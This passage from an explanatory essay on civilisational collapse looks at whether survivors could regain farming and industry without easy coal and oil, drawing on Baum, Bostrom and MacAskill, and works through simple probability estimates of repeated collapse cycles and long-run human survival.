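Baum and colleagues think there is a substantial chance that farming would survive the catastrophe and only a small chance that people would lose it forever. They drew these probabilities by hand to emphasise how tentative the estimates are. History gives some support, since people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age.

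### Industry

Industry is a much harder case, because it began only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome were all advanced farming societies with large trade networks, but none industrialised independently. Economic historians disagree about why Britain did. Robert Allen stresses its expensive labour and cheap coal, which made machines worth buying. Joel Mokyr stresses the scientific ideas of the Enlightenment and the institutions that let entrepreneurs use them. If industry needed all of these conditions, survivors might wait a very long time for them to occur together again.

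Baum and colleagues therefore think a farming world is about as likely to regain industry as never to regain it. Bostrom is more optimistic and finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never be able to rebuild from. The disagreement is partly about time, since Bostrom sets no deadline for recovery, and partly about how much luck Britain needed to industrialize. Unlike 18th-century Britons, the survivors would have ruins, and perhaps books, to show them what is possible and roughly how it works.

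Survivors of a collapse would have less fuel, because people have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that this is a reason to leave coal in the ground. Without modern drills and pumps, survivors could mine only the seams near the surface. Leaving those seams alone now would save fuel for them and also limit climate change. But this would be hard to sustain in an industrial world that lasted for thousands of years, because every generation would have to protect the seams, even when it was short of energy.

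Without coal, survivors could burn wood. If managed woodland yields 5 tonnes of dry wood per hectare each year, replacing the coal that England and Wales burned in 1850 would have taken about 180,000 square kilometres of woodland, more than their total land area. But 400 million survivors could each have as much energy as people had in England and Wales in 1850 by harvesting about 4.4 million square kilometres, roughly a tenth of the world's present forests. Turning the wood into charcoal, which smelters need, would at least double the area required. The total supply of energy therefore looks sufficient, but transport is a harder problem, because wood is bulky and grows over a wide area, while a single coal mine can produce a lot of fuel.

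Wind and water could provide power too, and Baum and colleagues consider hydropower especially promising. Survivors would also find metal in cities and landfills, much of it already refined. A blacksmith can reheat and hammer scrap steel, which avoids extracting iron from ore, the most energy-intensive step.

Restarting industry without easily accessible coal and oil seems possible, but industry would probably develop more slowly than it did the first time and be concentrated near rivers and forests. Baum and colleagues expect each successive civilisation to be smaller than the last, mainly because of the missing fuel, though they have little confidence in this prediction.

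### Whether collapse could repeat forever

A civilisation that recovered could collapse again. Bostrom doubts that this cycle could continue forever, because its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, whatever its customs or form of government, without any of them learning to prevent it. It would also have to leave survivors every time. He expects any such series of collapses to end eventually in extinction, a stable civilisation or a transformation of the human condition.

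If each cycle has a 5% chance of ending in one of these ways, the chance that the cycles continue after the 50th is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

| Chance that a cycle is the last | Still cycling after 10 cycles | After 50 cycles | After 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% | practically 0 |

A breakthrough would become less likely with each cycle if every civilisation used up resources that the next one needed. If the 5% chance shrank by a fifth each time, there would be a 78% chance that the series never ended. But the chance of an ending cannot shrink to zero, because asteroids and eruptions would remain. At a natural extinction rate of one in a million a year, the species would last about a million years on average, however many civilisations rose and fell in that time. Bostrom's argument therefore rules out an endless series but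 allows a very long one.

A world that collapsed and never regained industry would still be a world without transformative technology. Its people would probably return to the Malthusian trap, but they might face a lower risk of extinction than people do now because they would have no working nuclear weapons or laboratories.

### What would persist

Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia seldom lasted more than about 300 years, but people in China have used the same family of written characters for over 3,000. The Inca Empire fell in the 16th century, but around 10 million people still speak its language, Quechua. A world without transformative technology could last in a similar way, with languages, crops and skills outliving the societies that developed them.

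Suppose an industrial civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average, recovery takes 500, and each collapse has a 1% chance of causing extinction. In 10,000 years there would be six or seven collapses, and people would spend about a third of that time without working hospitals. The first civilisation would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting the whole period, but humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving it.
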